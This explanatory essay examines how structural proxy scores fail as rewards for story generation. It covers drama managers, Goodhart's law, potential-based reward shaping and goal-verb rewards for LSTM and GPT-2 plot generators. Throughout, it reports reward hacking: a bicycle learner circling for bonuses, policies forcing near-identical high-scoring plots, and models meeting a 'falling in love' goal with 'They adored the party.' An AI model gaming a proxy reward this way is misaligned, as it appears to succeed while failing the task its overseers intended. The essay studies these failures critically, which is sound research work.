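# Structural proxies for story quality: how they fail as rewards and what this shows about rewarding coherence

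## What structural scores of stories are and why they were used as rewards

A structural proxy is a score that a program computes from features of a story's structure, such as events, emotional highs and lows, stages of the plot or the goals that characters reach. Researchers use it in place of a judgment of quality. Some use the score only to choose among finished stories. Others use it to train a story-writing program, which gradually comes to write stories that score higher but are not necessarily better.

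A five-sentence story will serve as an example:

> Mara finds a brass key in her late grandmother's coat. She tries it on every door in the house. It fits none of them. A neighbour mentions a shed the grandmother used to rent. The key unlocks the shed, and Mara finds a half-built boat inside.

A program can check this story for a required event, such as somebody unlocking something. It can rate each sentence from sad to happy and compare the resulting curve with a target, such as a dip followed by a recovery. It can also count the sentences that report a discovery by looking for verbs like "finds" and "discovers", which gives Mara's story a score of two. All of these are easy to compute, and none requires judging whether the story is good.

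### Why story quality is hard to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program makes choices, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the choices that led to higher rewards. The rule it uses to choose is called the policy. When a language model writes a story, the policy is the model itself, which chooses each next piece of text based on all the text so far.

In arithmetic or programming, the reward is easy to get because a computer can compare the answer with the correct one or run the code. Mara's story has no correct answer to compare it with. People can rate it, but training may need scores for many thousands of stories, and readers are slow, cost money and often disagree.

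Coherence adds another difficulty because the parts of a text must follow from and fit one another both locally, between neighbouring sentences, and globally, across the whole. If Mara's story ended with "The neighbour also mentions a cousin in Leeds," that sentence would follow well enough from the one before it but leave the key unexplained. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next small piece of text, so their basic training targets local coherence much more directly than global coherence. A reward for the whole story can target global coherence, but it is given only after the story is finished and doesn't show which earlier choices contributed to it.

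Researchers can also get a reward from a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model learns from preference data, typically pairs of texts with a person's choice between them, and then scores new texts. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. Both can respond to more of a story than a verb counter can, but it is harder to find out why either gave a particular score. With the discovery count, anyone can see which verbs were counted. There is also a case for measuring one attribute at a time. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a survey of the field, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend metrics for individual attributes of narrative over a single benchmark of "narrative quality". They also found that work on generating stories from narrative theory relies almost entirely on prompting, with no established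 reinforcement learning method.

One way to train a model on such a score is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. Given a prompt for a story about a key, the model might write four stories, with discovery counts of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so training makes the story with three discoveries more likely and the story with one discovery less likely, even if that story is the only readable one. If all four stories have the same count, the model learns nothing from the group.

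### From characters' goals to an author's score

The idea that a program could handle story structure is about as old as story generation. Liu and colleagues trace it to the linguist Joseph Grimes, whose program of around 1960 picked some of the 31 plot functions Vladimir Propp had identified in folktales, such as "the hero leaves home", and put them in their proper order.

Tale-Spin, which James Meehan built at Yale in the 1970s, worked from characters instead. It simulated a small world of talking animals and gave one of them a problem. For example, Joe Bear is hungry, so he needs honey. To get honey he must know where some is, so he decides to ask his friend Irving Bird, and to do that he must walk to Irving's tree. Each goal generates a smaller goal, and the story records Joe Bear's attempts to achieve them.

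Tale-Spin is best known for a story that goes wrong, in which Joe Bear keeps forming the same failed plan to bring Irving Bird a worm so that Irving will tell him where a worm is. In *EP 5.6*, a chapter on rereading the program, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) points out that the story came from an unfinished version in which characters could take up a goal that had already failed. Critics have taken the story as evidence of a defective plot structure, but Tale-Spin had no representation of plot, so the fault could only lie in its model of characters.

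Dehn made a more serious criticism of that absence in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (1981), arguing that characters want things to go well for themselves, whereas an author wants a good story. Her example was *The Empire Strikes Back*. A viewer would say that Han Solo and Princess Leia visit Solo's old friend Lando because they need somewhere to hide while they repair the ship. Dehn suggested that the more plausible reason from the author's side is that Solo had to be out of the action for a while so that Luke Skywalker could do something heroic. A simulation would need Lando in its world before the story began, and events might still not lead to him. If Dehn is right, a story in which every character acts sensibly towards a goal can still be poor, and a generator needs some representation of what the author is trying to achieve.

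Drama managers supplied one, in the form of a number. A drama manager is a program that watches a player move through an interactive story and intervenes to improve it. Joseph Bates proposed treating this as a search problem, and Peter Weyhrauch developed the approach in 1997 on *Tea for Three*, a simplified version of the detective game *Deadline*. The author supplies three things:

- plot points, which are the significant events that can happen, with constraints on their order (the player can't open the safe before finding it);
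- interventions, which can cause a plot point, block it, unblock it or hint at it;
- an evaluation function, which takes a finished sequence of plot points and interventions and returns a score.

The score is a weighted sum of features. *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) used seven, each ranging from 0 to 1, to score one day's events in a horror game. Location flow is higher when consecutive plot points happen in the same place. Thought flow is higher when they concern the same topic, so a player who finds a safe and then looks for its combination scores better than one who does something unrelated in between. Motivation measures how many plot points follow from something earlier that gave the player a reason for them. Plot mixing favours several subplots near the start, and plot homing favours a single subplot near the end. The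 last two features rate the drama manager. "Choices" measures how many different plot points could have come next at each step, and "manipulativity" penalises interventions that a player would notice.

An author could also specify a particular shape for the story. *Authoring an Interactive Narrative with Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, by Nelson, Ashmore and Mateas, does this for *The Guilty*, a game in which a captain of the guard investigates a murder he committed himself. The paper sets an ideal curve for how much of the backstory should be settled at each point and scores stories by how closely they match it.

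### What maximising the author's score produced

For each available intervention, Weyhrauch's program sampled complete stories that might follow and averaged their scores, then chose the intervention with the best average. On *Tea for Three*, the average managed story scored at the 97th percentile of unmanaged ones. Nelson and Mateas could not repeat this on *Anchorhead*, where the average managed story reached only the 64th percentile when the simulated player ignored hints.

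The next attempt replaced search with reinforcement learning. Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, trained a neural network over many thousands of simulated games to estimate the final score of an unfinished story. Only finished stories have real scores, so each estimate was adjusted towards the estimate one step later, which gradually carried information about endings back to early decisions. The best version was trained partly against a simulated player who steered towards bad stories.

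| Mean score, as a percentile of unmanaged stories | *Tea for Three* | *Anchorhead*, one subplot |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling search | 96.3 | 42.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary training | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, partly hostile player | 91.3 | 82.8 |

On the *Anchorhead* subplot, search was no better than leaving the player alone. Unmanaged stories fell into three clusters of quality, which suggests that a few early decisions determine a story's cluster, and the search didn't look far enough ahead to get those decisions right. The learned policies did much better. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can connect a score for a whole story to the individual choices that produce it.

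This result is not evidence that the stories were good, because the percentiles rank stories by the author's own score and the player was a program that picked mostly at random among the available plot points. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumes a sequence of abstract plot points is enough to judge a story by, and they listed tests with human players as future work.

They also gave the drama manager much greater powers, with interventions for every plot point in a larger portion of the game. The learned policy then scored consistently high, but the plots were nearly all identical, because the policy had found a very small range of high-scoring stories and forced them to happen every time. This was a complete success as measured by the score, but not for an author who wants people to play the game more than once.

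Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs*, responded by changing the objective from producing the highest-scoring story to making each possible story occur as often as the story's author specifies. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A trajectory is one whole path through the states, here one complete story. Roberts and colleagues set the target frequency to zero for stories scoring below 0.55 and let all the others occur, the better ones more often. Their algorithm builds a tree of possible stories and works backwards from the endings, finding at each branch the mix of interventions that gives the right frequencies. Sometimes no mix does, because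 the player's choices also affect the story. Bhat, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *A globally optimal algorithm for TTD-MDPs*, later found a method that provably gets as close to the target as possible.

In the 2006 tests this mostly worked, but the results depended on what the program did when the player left the part of the tree it had sampled. When the program fell back on search, almost no stories scored below the cutoff and the rest were well spread. When it did nothing, low-scoring stories were more common than with no drama manager.

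However, a system can vary its stories across playthroughs and still give players little freedom within each one. *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management* (Nelson and Mateas, 2008) made this point by counting interventions. The maximising system and the distribution-targeting one both made about 15 per story, in stories 16 plot points long, so the newer system still steered players heavily and only varied the direction. Nelson and Mateas fixed this by changing the score. When they raised the weight of "choices" from 15% to 50% of the total, both systems dropped to about 5 interventions per story. This remedy seems right as far as it goes, but it relies on the story's author noticing what the score is missing and having a feature that measures it.

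### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to fail once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a hundred people each write a five-sentence story, a program counts the discoveries in each story, and readers rate the stories from 1 to 10. For simplicity, stories with the same count get the same rating.

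| Discoveries | Number of stories | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

Across all hundred stories, the number of discoveries is a fairly good guide to quality, with a correlation of about 0.67. Mild selection on the count helps, raising the average rating from 4.96 for all the stories to 5.87 for the 30 with two or more discoveries. But the average falls to 5.2 for the five stories with the highest counts, and the top scorer is rated 2. That story, the only one with five discoveries, is a list: Mara finds a key, Mara finds a coin, and so on.

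A policy that trains on the count can go further than selection, because it can learn to write the list every time. This would be reward hacking: raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to stand for. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the idea into a definition. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy π with

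J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward and J is the average amount of it that a policy collects. In the example the base writers average 4.96 and the list-writer averages 2, so the list-writer is hacking. A policy that reached 5.1 would merely be a disappointment. The definition covers learned rewards as well as hand-written ones, and it remains in use, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). It also points to a remedy, which is to penalise the policy for straying from the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty has to be.

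Optimising a flawed proxy can still improve the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to G when M is very high. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with variances 2 and 1, the expected value of G among cases with M above a high threshold m is about 2m/3. This value keeps rising with m, even though the correlation between M and G among these cases shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. In the weak case G levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

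*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme values are more common in the discrepancy, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Loosely, the danger is greatest when a very high score is easier to get from the discrepancy than from the goal. A discovery count seems to carry this danger, since writing "Mara finds" five times is much easier than writing an excellent story.

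### Three ways for a score to fail

A poor story can get a high score for different reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The detector may be wrong. A program that looks for the verb "finds" will count "Mara finds it hard to sleep" as a discovery, and it will miss "Under the tarpaulin lay a boat." This is the easiest fault to check for, because someone can label the same sentences by hand and compare those labels with the program's.

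Even when the detector works, the feature it measures can omit what matters. If Mara discovers in the last sentence that she is allergic to shellfish, the count is still two, although the key and the search now lead nowhere. Nelson and Mateas described a similar problem in drama management, where a player may wander for a long time without triggering a plot point, and the sequence that the program scores stays the same. They suggested adding a "lull in action" plot point, which would fix only that omission. A pair of stories with equal scores is evidence of this kind of failure if readers clearly prefer one of them.

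Finally, optimisation can break the link between feature and quality. Leaving something out of a score may do no harm as long as writers supply it anyway. People who put a discovery in a story usually prepare for it, so in their stories the count of discoveries correlates with preparation, even though it doesn't measure it. Once the reward depends on the count alone, each sentence of preparation takes up room that another discovery could have had. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways such links can fail. Selection can push into an extreme region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the top scorer in the table. Someone can also act on the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades without teaching anything, and a policy that learns to insert "finds" does much the same. A correlation measured on ordinary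 stories can't reveal this, however large the sample, so the check has to use readers' opinions of stories that the trained model wrote.

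## Rewarding events that lie close to a goal event

The drama managers chose among plot points that an author had already written. A neural language model makes up the events itself, which saves the author that work but gives them no way to decide how the story ends. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2019) tried to restore that control in *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*. A user names a kind of event, such as a marriage, and training pushes the model towards plots that contain one.

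Tambwekar and colleagues used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards so that a model gets feedback before it reaches the goal. They rejected giving one point for a plot that reaches the goal and nothing for any other plot, because a model would rarely earn the point and so would rarely learn anything. They derived the intermediate rewards from a corpus of existing stories. If the goal is a marriage, for example, the model earns a reward for producing the kinds of event that tend to occur shortly before marriages in the corpus.

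### Event tuples and the update

The model works with event tuples rather than sentences. Each tuple reduces a sentence to its subject, verb class, object and one further noun, with "empty" in any unfilled slot. The verb classes come from VerbNet, a dictionary that groups English verbs by meaning and grammar. Nouns become broader categories ("cousin" becomes "relative") and characters become numbered persons. One tuple reads ⟨PERSON1, say-37.7-1, visit, empty⟩, which a human translator turned into "Alexander insisted on a visit." Because exact sentences almost never recur in a corpus, the model uses these abstract events, which recur often enough for a program to collect statistics on them. However, readers can't understand much of the output without a translator.

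The language model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time while carrying a memory forward. It first learned to predict the next event from the current one, on soap-opera-like plots taken from a corpus of film summaries. Training then continued with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The update is

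∇J(θ) = R(v′) · ∇ log P(e′ | e; θ)

where e is the current event, e′ is the next event, v′ is the verb class in e′, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters so that e′ becomes more likely after e. A positive reward R moves the model in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way, by an amount that grows with the size of the reward.

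The reward depends only on the verb, so a marriage event gets the same reward whoever marries and whether or not those characters have appeared before. The reward also covers only one event. The usual form of REINFORCE credits a choice with all the rewards that come after it, but here the reward for e′ is the same whether or not the plot later reaches a marriage, and no update rewards a whole plot. Any guidance towards global coherence therefore has to come from the corpus statistics behind R.

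### Computing the reward

The reward for a verb v, given a goal verb g, is a product:

R(v) = α × r₁(v) × r₂(v)

The distance term is

r₁(v) = log Σ (lₛ − dₛ(v, g))

where the sum runs over the stories in which v comes before g, lₛ is the number of events in story s, and dₛ is the number of events between v and g. A verb that sits close to the goal should get a high value. The frequency term is

r₂(v) = log (k / N)

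where N is how often v occurs in the corpus and k is how often it occurs before g. This should favour verbs that reliably lead to the goal. The last factor, α, is a normalisation constant.

Take a corpus of three stories, with only the verbs shown, and let the goal be "adore":

- Story A: travel, meet, talk, dance, adore
- Story B: meet, talk, write, quarrel, adore
- Story C: travel, dance, talk, leave

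"Dance" and "travel" each occur twice, once in a story that goes on to "adore", so both have a frequency term of log(1/2) = −0.69. In story A "dance" comes directly before "adore", which gives a distance term of log(5 − 0) = 1.61, while "travel" has three events in between, which gives log(5 − 3) = 0.69. Leaving α aside, the products are −1.12 for "dance" and −0.48 for "travel". The verb further from the goal gets the higher reward, although the distance term is meant to favor verbs closer to it.

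The trouble is that k/N is a fraction, and the log of a fraction is never positive. Multiplying by a negative number turns "closer is better" into "closer is worse". Two more verbs from the same corpus show why changing the sign of the whole product doesn't help:

| Verb | Distance term | Frequency term | Product | Product with sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meet | 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| travel | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
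| talk | 1.95 | −0.41 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| dance | 1.61 | −0.69 | −1.12 | 1.12 |

"Meet" is the only one of these verbs that always leads to "adore", and it scores zero. Flipping the sign correctly ranks "dance" above "travel" but puts "meet" last. The zero also removes the effect of distance. "Write" and "quarrel" occur once each, both times before "adore", so they also score exactly zero even though one is nearer the goal. "Leave" never comes before "adore" and has no score because the log of zero is undefined.

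Normalisation doesn't resolve this. A positive constant keeps the order in the product column, and a negative one gives the order in the last column. Rescaling the products to run from 0 to 1 also gives one of those two orders. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues, 2021) reprints the formula with minor changes (it counts stories instead of occurrences) and gives the constant as one divided by the number of verbs, which is positive. Using the fraction k/N without its log would work on the toy corpus, where "dance" would get 0.80 and "travel" 0.35. The experiments may have used a variant like this. Readers could check the code, which Tambwekar and colleagues released as *StoryPlot RewardShaping* with a warning that nobody maintains it.

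The distance term also adds up contributions across stories when it should probably average them. In the table, "talk" gets a higher distance term than "dance", even though "dance" comes right before the goal and "talk" never does. This is because "talk" appears before "adore" in two stories, which contribute 4 and 3, while "dance" has a single contribution of 5. The effect can be big in a large corpus. A verb like "say" that precedes the goal in 400 stories and contributes 4 each time has a distance term of log 1,600, or 7.4. A rarer verb that comes just before the goal in five stories and contributes 8 each time has a distance term of log 40, or 3.7. Dividing the sum by the number of stories before taking the log would fix this.

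### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Even if someone repaired the formula so that closer and more reliable verbs always earned more, the reward could still mislead. Researchers encountered this problem long before anyone applied reward shaping to stories.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Part of every circle led towards the goal and earned a reward, and the rest brought no penalty. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case, in which a robot footballer given a bonus for getting the ball vibrates against it to keep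 touching it and never tries to score.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a version small enough to work out by hand. A bicycle moves back and forth along a row of positions, losing 1 point for each move and gaining 100 for reaching the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. By repeating this pair of moves enough times, the bicycle can collect more points than it would get for reaching the goal.

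The cure is to charge 3 for each move away from the goal. The pair then brings in 2 − 4 = −2, exactly what it would have cost with no bonus at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bonuses of this form never change which policies are best.

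To see why, set γ to 1 and add up the bonuses along a path through states 0, 1, 2 and 3:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so all paths from a given start to the same final state collect the same total bonus, however long they are and however often they loop. If one policy was better than another before the bonus, it is better by the same margin afterwards, so near-best policies also stay near-best. With γ below 1, the discounted sum cancels in the same way. The requirement that paths share a final state matters for stories because a plot could stop at any event. If it stops at one with a high potential, it keeps a bonus that other plots don't get, unless the designer sets the potential of every ending to zero.

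Many reinforcement learning programs estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based bonuses leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at values set by the potential. The bonuses therefore act like a first guess that speeds up learning if it is good and gets corrected by experience if it isn't.

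Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the theorem to describe the full set of reward changes that keep the optimal policies the same. A bonus outside this set can still work. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on plain bonuses that aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

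The verb reward is a plain bonus in this sense. It rewards arriving at a verb near the goal and doesn't penalize moving away again. With the repaired formula, "dance" earns 0.80 every time, so a learner that added up its rewards over a plot could score well by repeating "dance" and never reaching "adore". The updates that Tambwekar and colleagues used don't add up rewards, so they encourage a different fault, which is picking the highest-scoring next verb regardless of where it leads.

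Turning the verb scores into potentials wouldn't fix this on its own. When each update uses one event, the term −Φ(s) is the same for every possible next event, so on average it doesn't affect which of them becomes more likely. The theorem is about total rewards, and it assumes the bonuses are added to another reward that expresses the real task. Here there is no other reward. If a model were trained on whole plots with only potential-based bonuses, every plot from the same start would earn the same total and the model would learn nothing. To have the theorem's guarantee, the method would need a reward for reaching the goal event, with the potentials added as guidance.

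Ng and colleagues built something similar on a grid, and the idea carries over fairly naturally to plots. Their agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to a final square, and it lost 1 point per step. The potential depended on how many flags the agent had collected. Because the state included that number, the agent couldn't gain by revisiting the same flag. The verb reward, by contrast, keeps no record of what has already happened in the plot. Designers of step rewards for language agents face the same problem.

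### Clustering the verbs

Tambwekar and colleagues wanted to discourage the model from jumping straight to the goal, a fault that looks like the reverse of circling. A story that goes from a first meeting to a wedding in one step has little plot, so they restricted which verbs could follow which.

They sorted the verbs by reward and divided the sorted list into groups using Jenks natural breaks, which keeps the values within each group as close together as possible. Each event's verb had to come from the next group towards the goal after the previous event's group, so a plot could not skip ahead to the goal or move backwards. During training, when the model produced an event with a verb from any other group, the program replaced the verb with one from the required group.

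Sorting the toy corpus's verbs by the printed formula and dividing them into three groups puts "dance" first, "talk" and "travel" second, and "meet", "write" and "quarrel" in the group nearest the goal. A model that followed these groups would have its lovers dance, then talk, then meet. The stories run the other way. In story A, "meet" comes before "talk", which comes before "dance". Part of the problem is that three stories are far too few for good statistics. But the reward also mixes how near a verb is to the goal with how reliably the goal follows it, so a ranking by reward need not match the order in which things happen.

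The replacement step also changes what the update does. REINFORCE assumes that the model itself produced the event it is learning from. In that case it doesn't matter much if all the rewards are negative, because the probabilities have to add up to one and the model can't make every event less likely. The model learns from which rewards are higher than others. When the program has swapped in a verb, the sign of the reward matters, because a positive reward makes the model imitate the swap and a negative one makes it avoid it. Training did get the clustered model to its goals, so the rewards were presumably positive when they entered the update. If so, the model could learn to move from group to group largely by imitation, whatever the exact sizes of the rewards.

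### What training produced

Tambwekar and colleagues trained for two goals, falling in love (VerbNet class admire-31.2) and getting married (marry-36.2). They compared the original language model with two versions trained on the reward, one that also used the verb groups ("clustered") and one that did not ("unrestricted"). The table also gives figures for human-written plots held out of training.

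| | Goal reached, admire | Goal reached, marry | Mean length in events, admire | Mean length in events, marry | Perplexity, admire | Perplexity, marry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written plots | 20.3% | 24.6% | 7.6 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Original model | 35.5% | 39.9% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Unrestricted | 15.8% | 24.1% | 7.3 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| Clustered | 94.3% | 93.4% | 4.9 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

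Clustering is an effective way to make a model reach a chosen kind of event. Averaged over the two goals, the clustered model achieved its goal 93.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the original model and 19.9% for the unrestricted one.

The reward by itself roughly halved the goal achievement rate compared with no reward. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for adding the groups. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that, in the earlier work, naively rewarding closeness to the goal verb led the model to skip to the end of the story in a single step. A model that did this would reach its goal almost every time, in very short plots. But the unrestricted model in the table reached its goal about one time in five, and its plots were about as long as the human-written ones. The skipping may have happened in earlier, unpublished runs. The clustered model produced the shortest plots in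 the table, probably because the number of groups between the opening verb and the goal determines how many steps a plot takes.

The sign problem would explain why the unrestricted model did so badly. If the program multiplied the two terms as printed, with a positive constant, it would have steered the model away from verbs close to the goal. This is a guess about what the program computed, but it fits the results.

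The figures also weaken the case against the simplest reward, a single point for reaching the goal. The original model already reached the goal in more than a third of its plots, so it would have received this reward quite often, at least for goals as common as these. This reward would have been a useful comparison, and it would have rewarded whole plots.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, or here real events, so lower is better. A perplexity of 48 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely options. Both trained versions had much lower perplexity than the original model. For the admire goal, the unrestricted model had the lowest perplexity but reached the goal least often. Predicting typical plots and reaching a chosen event therefore seem to be fairly separate abilities. Tambwekar and colleagues give perplexity limited weight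 because a plot unlike anything in the corpus may still be good.

### "They adored the party"

The 94% goal achievement rate for falling in love is less impressive than it sounds, given what counted as achieving the goal. The paper prints one plot from the clustered model alongside its human translation. In it, the narrator's cousin dies, Alexander insists on a visit and meets a woman, and Barbara commiserates with him. Then some people hug, a gathering disperses to Hawaii, and a community remembers the trip. The plot ends with "They robbed the pack" and "They adored the party."

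The last sentence meets the goal because "adore" belongs to the admire class, though nobody in the plot falls in love. "They hugged" would also have met the goal in the experiment on getting married, because its tuple has the verb class marry-36.2.

VerbNet's *admire-31.2* has 47 verbs in its main group, including "adore", "cherish" and "treasure" but also "abhor", "detest", "loathe" and "dread". A subclass contains both "love" and "hate". This grouping suits VerbNet's purposes, since all these verbs describe an emotional reaction to something and fit into similar sentences. But the class is a poor test for romance, because "They loathed the party" would have scored as well as a sentence about love.

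The program detected the class correctly, so a better parser wouldn't have helped. The mistake was using the class to stand for falling in love. Requiring the object to be a person would exclude the party, but the reward still wouldn't depend on whether earlier events had led up to the romance.

### What readers thought

Few people can judge a plot written as tuples, so Tambwekar and colleagues trained 26 people to translate the tuples into short sentences. The translators worked alone and then in pairs to agree on a final version. They were told to stay faithful to the tuple, without adding details or choosing a better verb, even if it would improve the plot. If a second neural network had done the translating, readers would have been judging both networks at once.

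The study used five plots from the clustered model, five from the original model and three written by people. Tambwekar and colleagues recruited 175 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and removed 25 who hadn't answered all the questions properly. Each participant read one plot of each kind and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with nine statements about each.

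Readers rated the clustered model's plots significantly higher than the original model's for having events in a plausible order and for following a single plot. They also rated them higher for whether each sentence made sense next to its neighbours, but not significantly. Ratings of quality and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two models. The human-written plots scored significantly higher than both models' plots on plausible order and quality.

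A model that predicts each event from the previous one tends to produce plots that lose direction, and the two statements that improved are among those most directly related to this problem. But five plots per model is very few. With 150 readers, the study gives a good idea of how people rate those five plots but little evidence of how they would rate another five, and Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not be representative.

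How they picked the plots also matters. They drew opening events at random until they had plots of 5 to 10 events, partly to ensure that the clustered model's plots had reached the goal. That model's plots averaged 4.9 events for the admire goal, so the lower limit excluded a good share of its usual output. Readers therefore saw its longer plots that had reached the goal, and such plots may seem to follow a single storyline more than plots that simply stop.

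Tambwekar and colleagues counted it as a success that none of the other ratings dropped significantly, reasoning that training on a reward can easily damage whatever the reward doesn't measure. That is a fair worry, but a study with five plots per model could miss a moderate drop in quality as easily as a moderate rise.

Readers never saw plots from the unrestricted model, so the study can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the verb groups and the swapping. Swapping is possible only because a tuple has a slot for the verb. In a full sentence, a new verb can turn the rest into nonsense. Alabdulkarim and colleagues had this problem when they applied the same reward to GPT-2.

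## The same goal reward applied to GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, writes ordinary sentences, so readers can judge its stories without a translator. Since swapping verbs doesn't work in full sentences, Alabdulkarim and colleagues tried two other ways of steering it towards a goal. They first trained the model itself on the goal reward, then tried leaving the model unchanged and training a much smaller network to choose among the sentences it wrote.

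Both started from a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on 1,102 science fiction plots. This model was the baseline and had not been trained toward a goal. The goals were again verb classes, admire-31.2 and discover-84.

### Training the writer and choosing among its sentences

The first system is GPT2-RS, where RS stands for "reward shaping". GPT-2 reads a sentence from the corpus and writes the next one, and a program looks up the new verb in the ordered groups. A verb from the same group as the previous verb, or from the next group towards the goal, gets its full reward. A verb that skips ahead gets a fraction of it, and one that moves backwards gets nothing. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small, then makes the better-rewarded sentences more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the baseline. As in the earlier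 work, training covers only single steps from one sentence to the next, not whole stories.

In the second system, KG-DQN, the writer is frozen. At each step it produces 25 candidate sentences, and a program throws out any that are incomplete or have no verb. A deep Q-network then estimates, for each candidate, how much reward the story will collect from that point on. It bases the estimate on the candidate and on a knowledge graph, which is a list of facts extracted from the story so far. For Mara's story, the graph would include ⟨Mara, finds, key⟩ and ⟨key, unlocks, shed⟩. Training moves each estimate towards

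y = r + γ max Q(G′, a′)

where r is the reward for the chosen sentence, G′ is the updated graph, a′ ranges over the next candidates, Q is the network's own estimate and γ is 0.99. The second term lets a choice earn credit for what follows it, which GPT2-RS's single-step training can't do. The verb groups still have a say, because the program first looks for candidates that lead to the next group and considers the others only if there are none.

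Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested a combined system, in which the KG-DQN selector chose among sentences generated by GPT2-RS, and a DQN without the graph. Each system added up to 15 sentences to each of 472 held-out opening sentences.

| | Goal reached, admire | Goal reached, discover | Mean sentences, admire | Mean sentences, discover | Stories repeating a four-word run, admire | Stories repeating a four-word run, discover |
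|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline GPT-2 | 16.7% | 18.9% | 15.0 | 15.3 | 36% | 34% |
| GPT2-RS | 42.0% | 33.5% | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3% | 5% |
| DQN, no graph | 72.3% | 96.2% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 23% | 11% |
| KG-DQN | 91.7% | 98.1% | 4.8 | 4.7 | 13% | 11% |
| Combined | 94.7% | 98.7% | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4% | 5% |

### How much 25 tries can do

The goal rates of the selecting systems look like strong evidence that the network learned to plan. A rough calculation makes them less impressive. If the baseline reaches "admire" in 16.7% of stories with 15 chances each, about 1.2% of its sentences contain a goal verb. The chance that at least one of 25 candidates contains one is then

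1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁵ ≈ 26%

An untrained rule that picked a goal verb whenever one appeared would reach the goal within 15 rounds about 99% of the time, and its stories would average between four and five sentences, including the opening. The same calculation for "discover" gives nearly the same result. These numbers are close to KG-DQN's actual figures.

The calculation treats the candidates as independent, but 25 continuations of the same story presumably resemble one another, so the true chance is lower. The DQN without the graph reached "admire" only 72% of the time, so success wasn't automatic. Still, an experiment would need to compare the goal rate with this rule's before treating it as evidence of planning. Another useful comparison would apply the verb groups to the 25 candidates with no network.

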